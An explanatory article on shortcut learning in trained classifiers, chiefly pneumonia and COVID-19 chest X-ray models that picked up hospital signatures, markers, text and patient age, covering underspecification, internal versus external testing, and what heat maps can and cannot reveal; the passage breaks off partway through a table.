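# Shortcut learning: how trained models come to depend on their training context, and whether explanations reveal it

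## What a shortcut is and why test scores miss it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a trained model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, instead of on the thing its developers wanted it to recognise. Such a model scores well in its developers' tests but poorly when used in other surroundings. A well-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach. A study of pneumonia models at three hospital systems found that the feature can be as slight as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers long worked on the problem under separate names, including dataset bias, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was watching the questioners' faces). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues,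 2020) brought this work together and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

### Training, testing and overfitting

To build a classifier for pneumonia, developers collect chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled as showing pneumonia or not. The classifier is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the pixels of an image into a score. Training runs the labelled images through this calculation in batches, compares each score with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs or bacteria. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that training supplies only images and labels, with no account of how to get from one to the other, so the classifier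 can use any feature that lowers the error.

A model with enough weights can in effect memorise its training images and then do badly on all others, a well-known problem called overfitting. To detect it, developers routinely set aside a random fifth or so of the images before training, called the held-out test set, and score the finished model only on those. Memorised answers don't help with new images, so an overfitted model scores poorly and the developers notice.

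However, the random split also makes the test images as similar to the training images as they can be, because both sets come from the same hospitals and machines and reflect the same technicians' habits. (Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed.) If a token marks the X-rays of a hospital with many pneumonia patients, it appears in the same proportion of the test images, so a model that relies on the token scores well on the test.

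Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of this by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same sort well, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller), and testing a network on more pictures of the same sort can't show which rule it learned.

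| Rule for stars and moons | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white (no solution) | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorised pictures (overfitting) | works | fails | fails |
| Position in the frame (shortcut) | works | works | fails |
| Shape (intended rule) | works | works | works |

The network learned position rather than shape partly because of its design. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut. Another reason is that training favours whatever is easier to learn. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplicity bias, by which networks tend to learn a simple pattern, such as a background, over an intricate one, such as an animal's form, even when both predict the label equally well. Noise also matters.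 A faint shadow on a lung is harder to detect than a metal token, so the token may well be the better predictor in the training data.

The field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a candidate that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the model is in use. This definition fits the token and the faint shadow but not the stars and moons, where the network used position even though shape alone settles the answer and position adds nothing. The 2020 definition covers both situations because it is based on behaviour on new data, but people must still say which rule they intended,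 and they may disagree. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed the literature and found that researchers object to correlations on four different grounds: irrelevance to the task, failure on new data, unlikeness to human reasoning, and harm. A hospital's token is objectionable on any of them. A record of which tests a doctor ordered is harder to classify because it is relevant and a colleague might well use it, but it may still mislead at another hospital.

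### Two clinics and a marker

A hypothetical example shows how much a shortcut can raise a test score. Clinic A is a specialist centre where 80 percent of the patients scanned have the disease, and clinic B is a general practice where 20 percent do. Each contributes 1,000 images, and technicians at clinic A put a small letter in the corner of each of their images. Developers pool the images, hold out 200 from each clinic for testing and train a classifier on the rest. The classifier ends up using only the letter, giving a high disease score to images that have it and a low score to the others.

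The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC (area under the curve). It equals the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties broken at random (*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, 2019). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The test set contains 200 sick patients, of whom 160 have the letter on their image, and 200 healthy ones, of whom 40 do. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, the probability that only the sick patient has the letter is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the classifier ranks these pairs correctly. The probability that both or neither have it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and random tie-breaking ranks half of these pairs correctly. A model that has learned nothing about the disease therefore gets a respectable AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

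Now clinic C buys the classifier. Its technicians use no letter, so every patient gets the same low score, every pair ties, and the AUC is 0.5. Suppose 20 percent of clinic C's patients are sick. The classifier labels every patient healthy and is right 80 percent of the time, the same accuracy it had on the original test set. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would see no change, even though the classifier missed every sick patient.

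The test data from the original clinics also contained evidence of the shortcut. Within clinic A every image has the letter, so the AUC is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 within clinic B. The overall AUC of 0.80 comes entirely from comparing patients across clinics. Scoring the clinics separately would have exposed the problem, but that requires a record of which clinic each image came from and someone who suspects that it matters.

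A classifier could learn to use the letter only because the two clinics' images were pooled, since the letter never varies within either clinic. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves a general version of this for robot control, showing that shortcuts arise when a training set combines smaller collections that each vary little internally but differ a lot from one another. A developer who adds a second hospital for variety can make shortcut learning more likely.

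A shortcut can still work on data from a new source. If clinic D happens to put the same letter on its urgent cases, the classifier will do fairly well there. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows mathematically, for a model with one reliable feature and one shortcut feature, that the same trained model can be harmless on one new source and fail on another. It does worse than chance where the cue's link with the label reverses. A good result at one new site is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at the next.

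### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that retraining the classifier on the same images often does not reproduce the same flaw. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores.

Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In its early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The early case counts can determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 and another with β = 0.7 and D = 2 would both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. Yet under the standard equations, the first peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second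 with under 5 percent. Which pair of values a fitting program returns depends on where its search began.

Neural networks behave in a similar way. The team trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values of the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set was small (287 images, against 3,712), but a statistical test that accounted for its size still supported the difference. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable risk estimates on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on the fifth.

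Ordinary test scores may also be a poor guide to which copy will work best on other populations. In a separate experiment, the same team built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure, all about equally good on British test data. Performance on that data had a correlation of only 0.135 with performance on people outside that group. D'Amour and colleagues compare a held-out test to a contract about average performance on future data from the same source. The test is sound for that purpose, but it does not identify which of the many possible rules the model learned. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds that, in medical imaging, this variation between training runs means developers need more evidence before calling one model better than another.

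### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses new data from the training sites, and an external test uses data from other sites. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) caution in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that a separate dataset from a similar population and setting shows only that a result is reproducible. Data from a different setting is needed to show whether the model works in other settings. This matters far more for detecting shortcuts, because a similar setting may well contain the same cues.

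*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) reports that fewer than half of new clinical models get an external test, and that performance is generally lower when they do. Of 90 publications that appeared to report such a test, about a fifth only discussed it as future work. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that a third of its studies included external tests, in which AUCs often fell by 0.05 to 0.1.

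A fall of that size does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because different patients, laboratory reference ranges and coding habits can also produce one. Hospitals seldom have a clean way to separate these causes, but laboratory experiments can do it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots that act on verbal instructions. In training, each task is paired with an irrelevant visual cue. In the harder test, the instruction calls for one task while the cue matches another, and the researchers count how often the robot attempts the cue's task.

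### Dependences that nobody wrote down

The documents that accompany a model record what its developers know, such as where the data came from, who the patients were and how the model scored. A shortcut is a property of the trained weights, and the developers have usually not noticed it, so even honest documents usually omit it. A full description of the data would not be enough to reveal it either, because the description could mention Clinic A's letter without anyone realising that the classifier used it.

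Such dependences come in three kinds. The easiest to understand is dependence on a visible marker in the image. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review of cancer imaging, mentions surgical clips and text annotations. Dermatologists draw around suspicious skin lesions in ink, and one skin-cancer classifier relied strongly on the ink. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* covers videos of gallbladder surgery, where the visible equipment acts as the marker.

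A site signature is a trace of the hospital, laboratory or machine that produced the data. Some signatures, such as a scanner's noise pattern or the exact tint of a laboratory's stain, run through the whole image, and a person looking at one image sees nothing unusual.

The remaining kind of shortcut comes from a local practice that shapes the data, and it may involve no foreign object. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood value that reveals the injury, in a routine morning panel, and they order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The hour of a test is therefore a clue to what the staff already thought. The researchers ran an intervention test, in which they changed chosen features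 of the input and measured the effect on the output. They shifted each record in time, and in a second version they also deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Fifteen versions of the model had scored almost equally on the ordinary test, but their scores fell and spread apart on the altered records. Timing doesn't reflect only staffing, because kidney function also varies over the day. But in a preliminary trial, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, which suggests that the original gained nothing there by depending on them.

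### What explanations offer

Nobody can read a rule off millions of weights, so researchers have devised ways to explain a model's decisions. Most are post hoc explanations, which apply a separate method to the finished model. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, often as a heat map. Concept-based methods measure how much the output depends on a concept people can name, such as a chest drain. Other methods find the training examples that most influenced a decision. Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer. Some developers instead build models with rules short or simple enough for a person to inspect.

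Whether any of these would expose a shortcut depends on the cue. A heat map that highlights a letter in the corner is hard to misread, at least for someone who knows that letters matter. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered parts of medical images to find out which parts classifiers used, reports a harder case in glaucoma detection. The AUCs did not reveal a shortcut, and the explanation method could highlight the correct region of the eye while the model used the wrong feature inside it.

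Each documented case therefore raises the questions of what the model depended on, how people found out, and whether an explanation method would have revealed the dependence before someone took the model to a new site.

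## Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found much the same situation in real X-rays as in the hypothetical example of clinics A and B. They wanted to know whether a network trained to detect pneumonia at one hospital system would work at another, and they knew of no earlier study that had checked this for X-ray networks. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), a research hospital in Maryland, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from a network of care providers in Indiana.

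| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

An X-ray from Mount Sinai was about 28 times as likely to have a pneumonia label as one from NIH. A network that could tell the two sources apart could therefore use the source as strong evidence about the label, without using any information from the lungs.

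### Training and test results

The team copied the design of CheXNet, a well-known pneumonia detector. It is a convolutional network with about seven million weights that takes images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one version on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. They used 70 percent of the patients at each of these two hospitals for training, 10 percent to decide when to stop training, and 20 percent for the internal test. No patient appeared in more than one group. For the pneumonia networks, the team used the Indiana X-rays only as an external test.

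| AUC of the network trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on a single hospital's X-rays did clearly worse at the other hospital than at its own. Their scores also fell at Indiana, but by amounts that chance could explain. The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had by far the best internal score, 0.931, but its score dropped to 0.815 at Indiana.

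The AUC of 0.931 is misleading even for the two training hospitals. When the same network ranked only Mount Sinai X-rays, its AUC was 0.805, and for NIH X-rays alone it was 0.733. Those figures are close to what the single-hospital networks achieved on X-rays from their own hospitals. Pooling the data had hardly changed how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones within a hospital, even though its AUC on the combined X-rays was much higher.

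### What the hospital's name is worth

Imagine a model that never sees an image and knows only the hospital's name. It gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Its true positive rate, *t*, is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of the other X-rays that do. Counting random pairs as for the two clinics, with half credit for ties, gives *t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)], which simplifies to

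AUC = (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2.

The combined test set held 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the published pneumonia rates, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 265 of the NIH X-rays were positive. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 2,869 of the 3,134 positives, so *t* is 0.915, and 5,519 of the 27,316 negatives, so *f* is 0.202. This gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this baseline, which they added after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

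The same counts account for the pooled network's AUC of 0.931. If one positive and one negative X-ray are picked at random, the positive one comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH about 73 percent of the time. The reverse happens 2 percent of the time, while both come from Mount Sinai in 18 percent of pairs and from NIH in 7 percent. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would get all of the 73 percent right and none of the 2 percent. If it also matched the pooled network's AUCs within each hospital, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, its overall AUC would be 0.929. This doesn't prove that the network separated the hospitals so strictly, but it could reach its score without being any better at detecting pneumonia than its results at the separate hospitals indicate.

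Some of the ranking across hospitals may have been legitimate. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that NIH had less pneumonia, yet its scores imply that it ranked about 89 percent of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with about 98 percent for the pooled network. Sicker patients with more obvious signs could account for some of the Mount Sinai network's success.

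The pooled network would perform worse in a hospital than its score of 0.931 suggests. The team set each test's threshold so that the network caught about 95 percent of the pneumonia cases. The network then wrongly flagged 29 percent of the negative X-rays in the combined test set, but 77 percent at both Indiana and NIH when each was tested alone.

Still, the pooled network had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, so the study does not show that pooling made it worse there. Nor does the study support the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that the model predicted well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Like the letter at clinic A, the hospital's name alone would give an AUC of 0.5 within each hospital, but the network reached 0.805 and 0.733.

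### Moving the pneumonia between hospitals

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in much more than their pneumonia rates, so the team ran an experiment that varied only the rates. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, with equal rates for men and women, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The team trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the same mixture and on patients from Indiana. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula above to the rates, and is not from the study.

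| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from the hospital's name alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The five networks' ranking by internal AUC is the exact reverse of their ranking at Indiana, so a developer who chose by internal score would have picked the worst network for Indiana.

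The internal result is firmer than the external one. All four unbalanced networks beat the balanced one internally by more than chance would explain, but at Indiana the 95 percent confidence intervals of the best and worst networks overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The most lopsided sets also drew about 99 percent of their pneumonia cases from one hospital, so those networks trained on less varied examples of the disease, which may also have hurt their performance at Indiana. The experiment is still the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because the internal score was higher than with the balanced set whichever hospital had more pneumonia.

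### Heat maps from a different network

The experiment changed the training data but not the images, so the team could not tell from it which marks revealed the hospital. To investigate those marks, they trained a separate network to predict the source of an X-ray. It correctly classified 99.95 percent of NIH test images, 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai's and 95.6 percent of Indiana's.

They then drew class activation maps, a form of feature attribution that works with the last stage of a convolutional network. At that stage the network has reduced the image to a grid of 7 by 7 regions, each described by a list of feature strengths. To name a hospital, the network multiplies each feature by a weight for that hospital and adds up the results. A class activation map does the same sum for each region separately:

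score of a region for a hospital = sum over features of (weight for that hospital × strength in that region) + a constant.

A further step turns the three hospitals' scores for a region into probabilities that add up to 1. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, the probability for NIH was at least 95 percent in an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions. The count per image ranged from 21 to all 49.

A heat map of these scores would show high values almost everywhere, so for their example pictures the researchers subtracted the other two hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each region, and then subtracted the image's average. This left the regions that counted for more than the rest. They prominently included a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side.

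These pictures became the best-known part of the study, and later accounts often describe them wrongly. The maps came from the network trained to identify hospitals, a task that didn't require detecting disease. Bell and Wang write that they revealed a pneumonia model using the token instead of the lungs. Mahmood et al. (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations in Radiology*, likewise say that the system had unexpectedly learned to identify metal tokens. Zech and colleagues concluded only that a model *can* use such a token to predict disease where the token and the disease rate are correlated. They report no maps of the pneumonia network and no test of whether covering the tokens changed its pneumonia scores.

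Mistaking the token for the only cue makes it seem that developers could easily fix the problem by cropping the token out. Most regions of the image indicate which hospital it came from, so a model could still identify the hospital after cropping.

The 35.7 regions leave some doubt, because by the last stage of a deep network each region's features draw on a wide area of the image. A region in the middle may therefore respond partly to a mark near the edge. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a test that avoids this problem, using four public collections of chest X-rays (NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC from Boston and PadChest from Spain). They trained a network on only a square cut from the centre of each image. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the image, the network identified the right collection 73 percent of the time, against 25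 percent for guessing. It could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6 percent of the time.

### Differences that people found by looking

X-rays can also differ systematically between departments of the same hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers learned why only when they inspected the images by eye. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air showing white, and distinctive text. These differences are easy to see when two such images are side by side, but nobody had compared them that way before the network got its perfect score.

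The wards also had more pneumonia than the emergency department (41.1 percent compared with 32.8 percent), so a model built for Mount Sinai alone could use the scanner as a cue. Hospitals generally use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The published counts imply that around 40 percent of the portable scans had a pneumonia label, compared with roughly 15 percent of Mount Sinai's other X-rays. Predicting pneumonia within the hospital based only on whether a scan was portable would give an AUC of about 0.6. Part of the 0.805 may therefore come from the type of scan, and scoring each hospital separately would not reveal this.

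### Different labels and 39 positives

The label "pneumonia" had a different meaning in each of the three sources. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand. NIH used software with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports themselves and trained a program to label the rest, counting a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), gives the program's results on 122 reports it had not trained on. The program found 34 of the 41 positive reports and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

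Mount Sinai's high rate is therefore due partly to generous labelling and partly to its patients, most of whom were inpatients, whereas Indiana's were all outpatients. When a network trained at Mount Sinai does worse at NIH, it may be relying on a shortcut, or it may have learned a broader definition of pneumonia than the one used for NIH's labels. The researchers say they lacked the patient details to separate such causes.

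Another weakness is that Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, which makes the results there imprecise. The pooled network's AUC at Indiana could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The two single-hospital networks showed no clear drop there, but with so few positives this is poor evidence that they transferred well. The team also didn't set an analysis plan in advance. This makes the engineered experiment more valuable than the comparisons that prompted it, because it tested a specific prediction.

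### When a second hospital makes results worse

Compton and colleagues studied pooling on a larger scale. For each of their four collections and nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"), they trained one network on a single hospital's X-rays and another on those X-rays plus a second hospital's. They then tested both networks on images from both hospitals. This should favour the second network, which had trained on X-rays from both.

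They scored the networks by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images, which are the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital. An AUC over all the images can rise while accuracy falls in one of these groups, and the 0.931 is an example. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43 percent. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, it did so in 51 percent.

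The pattern of errors suggests a shortcut. Suppose hospital A has more disease than hospital B. A rule that labels everyone at A sick and everyone at B healthy is right about sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong about the rest. If a network starts to use this rule, its accuracy should rise for the patients who fit it and fall for those who don't. That happened in 37 of the 47 cases. Better recognition of the disease itself should not reduce accuracy for any group.

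Detection of pneumonia often got worse, while detection of an enlarged heart almost always improved. The authors suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital as a cue. However, the scores were low to begin with, and the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16. This measure also depends on the cutoff a network uses to separate sick from healthy, so adding a hospital with little disease could reduce the score by making the network less likely to classify anyone as sick.

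The researchers then equalised the hospitals' disease rates, as in the balanced set of the earlier experiment, by discarding images, mostly healthy ones, from the hospital with less disease. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had worsened the result, balancing improved it 45 times, but only 33 of the balanced networks beat the one trained on a single hospital. Where the added data had helped, balancing worsened the result in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it left less data for training.

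Compton and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from each disease network's internal description of an image, taken just before the network's final decision. The classifier was almost always right, even for hospitals whose images the network had not been trained on. This shows that the information was available to the network, but not that the network used it for its diagnosis.

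### Signatures inside the lungs

Researchers have since found hospital signatures in other settings, including COVID-19 detectors and models that analyze tissue slides. For ordinary chest X-rays, work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the signature remains detectable after drastic attempts to remove it. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network that identified almost perfectly which of the same four collections an image came from. Their disease models performed much worse when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. Some of those external AUCs are close to 0.5, far below the ones from 2018, so differences in labels or image preparation may have contributed to the drop.

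Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove the easy clues to which collection an image came from. NIH and PadChest images came in a different file format from the other two, which may help explain why a tiny square was enough to separate those pairs. Dack and Dai converted every image to one format and size, cropped it to the lungs, and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually appear. A network still identified the collection with 99.3 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 99.0 percent when they removed everything but the heart, lungs and nearby vessels. When they shuffled all the pixels, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of brightness values, accuracy was still around 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

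The network's heat maps highlighted mainly the lungs. A radiologist would probably find such a map reassuring beside a pneumonia diagnosis, but this network had not learned to detect pneumonia and only identified which collection an X-ray came from. A heat map can show that a network used the lung area without showing whether it used signs of disease or the brightness and texture typical of a hospital's images.

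This limits any check that compares heat maps with anatomy. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses outlines of the lungs and heart as its anatomical reference, and finds that radiologists' markings of disease lie almost entirely within the chest region. Heat outside that region is therefore a reasonable warning sign. The check can expose a visible cue such as a side marker, but it would miss a diffuse cue inside the lungs.

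Training a network to ignore the signature has had only partial success. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, could identify an image's source from their network's features with 98.9 percent accuracy. When they added a training penalty for features that revealed the source, this accuracy fell to 85.0 percent, still far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two sources.

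A signature does harm only if a model uses it and the signature's link with the disease changes at the new site. Some models do transfer well. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system for chest X-rays whose mean AUC was 0.994 at the institution that developed it and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Its sensitivity did shift at the new hospitals, because the developers had fixed its threshold using their own patients' scores.

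## COVID-19 detectors that read the source of the image

In the pneumonia study, both hospitals that supplied the training data had sick and healthy patients, so the hospital was only a partial clue to the diagnosis. In many COVID-19 datasets from 2020, however, the positive and negative images came from almost entirely different sources, so a network could get a near-perfect score by recognising where an image came from.

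The large public X-ray collections predated COVID-19. As *COVID-19 Detection Through Transfer Learning Using Multimodal Imaging Data* (2020) explains, anyone who wanted to train a detector in the first months had to combine several datasets. Most developers took their positive images from a repository that Cohen and colleagues had gathered from websites and PDF articles. In April 2020 it held 144 frontal X-rays of very uneven contrast and quality. The negative images came from older and far larger collections such as NIH's.

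Joseph Janizek, a researcher at the University of Washington, calls the extreme version of this problem "worst-case confounding" in an account by the university's Allen School of computer science (2021). All the positive images come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. A model that used only the source to classify images would then have an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.861 in the pneumonia study. Two safeguards also stop working. Developers can't test the model on each source separately or discard images to equalise disease rates across sources, because neither source has both positive and negative images.

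### Children and adults

In the best-known example, which concerns age, the negative images came from a popular collection of 5,863 X-rays of children. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists a dozen studies that took their healthy or pneumonia images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A small child's rib cage looks different from an adult's, and convolutional networks can learn size. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a detector with 98 percent accuracy that used 50 healthy images from the children's collection and 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository.

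The mistake was easy to make because, according to *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (2023), the collection came from a children's hospital but did not specify the patients' ages. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) states that such systems learned to recognise children instead of COVID-19. Ben Ahmed and colleagues say only that this is likely. Their wording fits the evidence better, since the conclusion is based on the make-up of the data and not on a test of those models.

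### High scores without the lungs

In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could identify the source of a chest X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They blacked out a large square in the centre of each image and trained the network to tell which of four collections it came from. The network distinguished Cohen's COVID-19 images from NIH's with an AUC of 0.93, and from the children's collection with an AUC of 0.99.

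In a second experiment, also with blacked-out centres, they trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, then tested them on a collection of negative images left out of training. The AUC was 0.68 when that collection was NIH's and about 0.4 when it was the children's X-rays. The researchers' explanation is that the networks had learned what the familiar negative images looked like and labelled everything else as COVID-19. The children's X-rays looked least like the familiar ones, so they got higher COVID-19 scores than the real COVID-19 cases.

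*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to COVIDx, a widely used dataset that merges five public collections. The team trained several networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal X-rays, then retrained them on images with the lungs removed. One version of COVID-Net, a prominent detector, had an accuracy of 0.913 both with and without the lungs. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 0.933 to 0.927. Cutting out the lungs leaves their outline, which might be a clue, so the team also blacked out whole rectangles around them. ResNet-50 still had an accuracy of 0.897.

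As with the hospital signatures, this shows that the information was available outside the lungs, but not that a network trained on whole images relied on it.

### The University of Washington audit

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated which features the networks used. Trained detectors were hard to obtain because researchers usually published only instructions for building them, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Because retraining can give a different model each time, the team built a network typical of dozens of published studies, and then hundreds of variants.

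Accuracy fell by half on X-rays from other hospital systems, according to the Allen School. Networks trained on a second dataset, drawn from a single region, had a similar drop, although the team had expected them to do better. Changing the network's design made little difference.

The researchers then drew heat maps to find out what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image, and the Allen School also mentions the diaphragm and the left and right side markers. It lists the patient's position as another cue. A heat map shows position less directly than it shows a marker, because a person who sees a highlighted diaphragm still has to work out why it matters. MIT Technology Review describes a model from a Cambridge group that predicted severe COVID-19 from whether a patient was lying down, since the sickest patients were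 more likely to be scanned in that position.

To check what the heat maps suggested, the team first used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images usually fooled the original detectors, so the changes included features that the detectors used. But a generative network can change many things at once, possibly including real signs of disease, so this test doesn't isolate any one cue.

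In the other, more specific test, the researchers swapped the written text between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The lungs stayed the same, so any change in a detector's output had to come from the text or from traces of the editing. Swapping is a better test than erasing, because an X-ray with a blank patch may look unlike anything in the training data and get a different score for that reason alone. The team found that the detectors' performance depended on the text.

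This confirms one cue but doesn't show how much of the detectors' accuracy came from it. The method also works only for cues that a person can cut out and paste, so it can't test the patient's position. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) later found a similar dependence in networks that identify frontal views. Networks trained on X-rays with text did significantly worse once the researchers removed the text.

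### What remained after cleaning the data

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove the obvious cues before training. They replaced the popular COVID-19 sources they had used in earlier work with three hospital collections, choosing files as close to the raw scans as they could get instead of images copied from PDFs. They left out the children's collection, kept only frontal views, and cropped each image to a box around the lungs, which removed the dates, letters and arrows in the corners. This gave them 655 X-rays of COVID-19 and 1,069 of other pneumonia.

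| Source of COVID-19 images | Source of pneumonia images | AUC on seen sources | AUC on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | Valencia region, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

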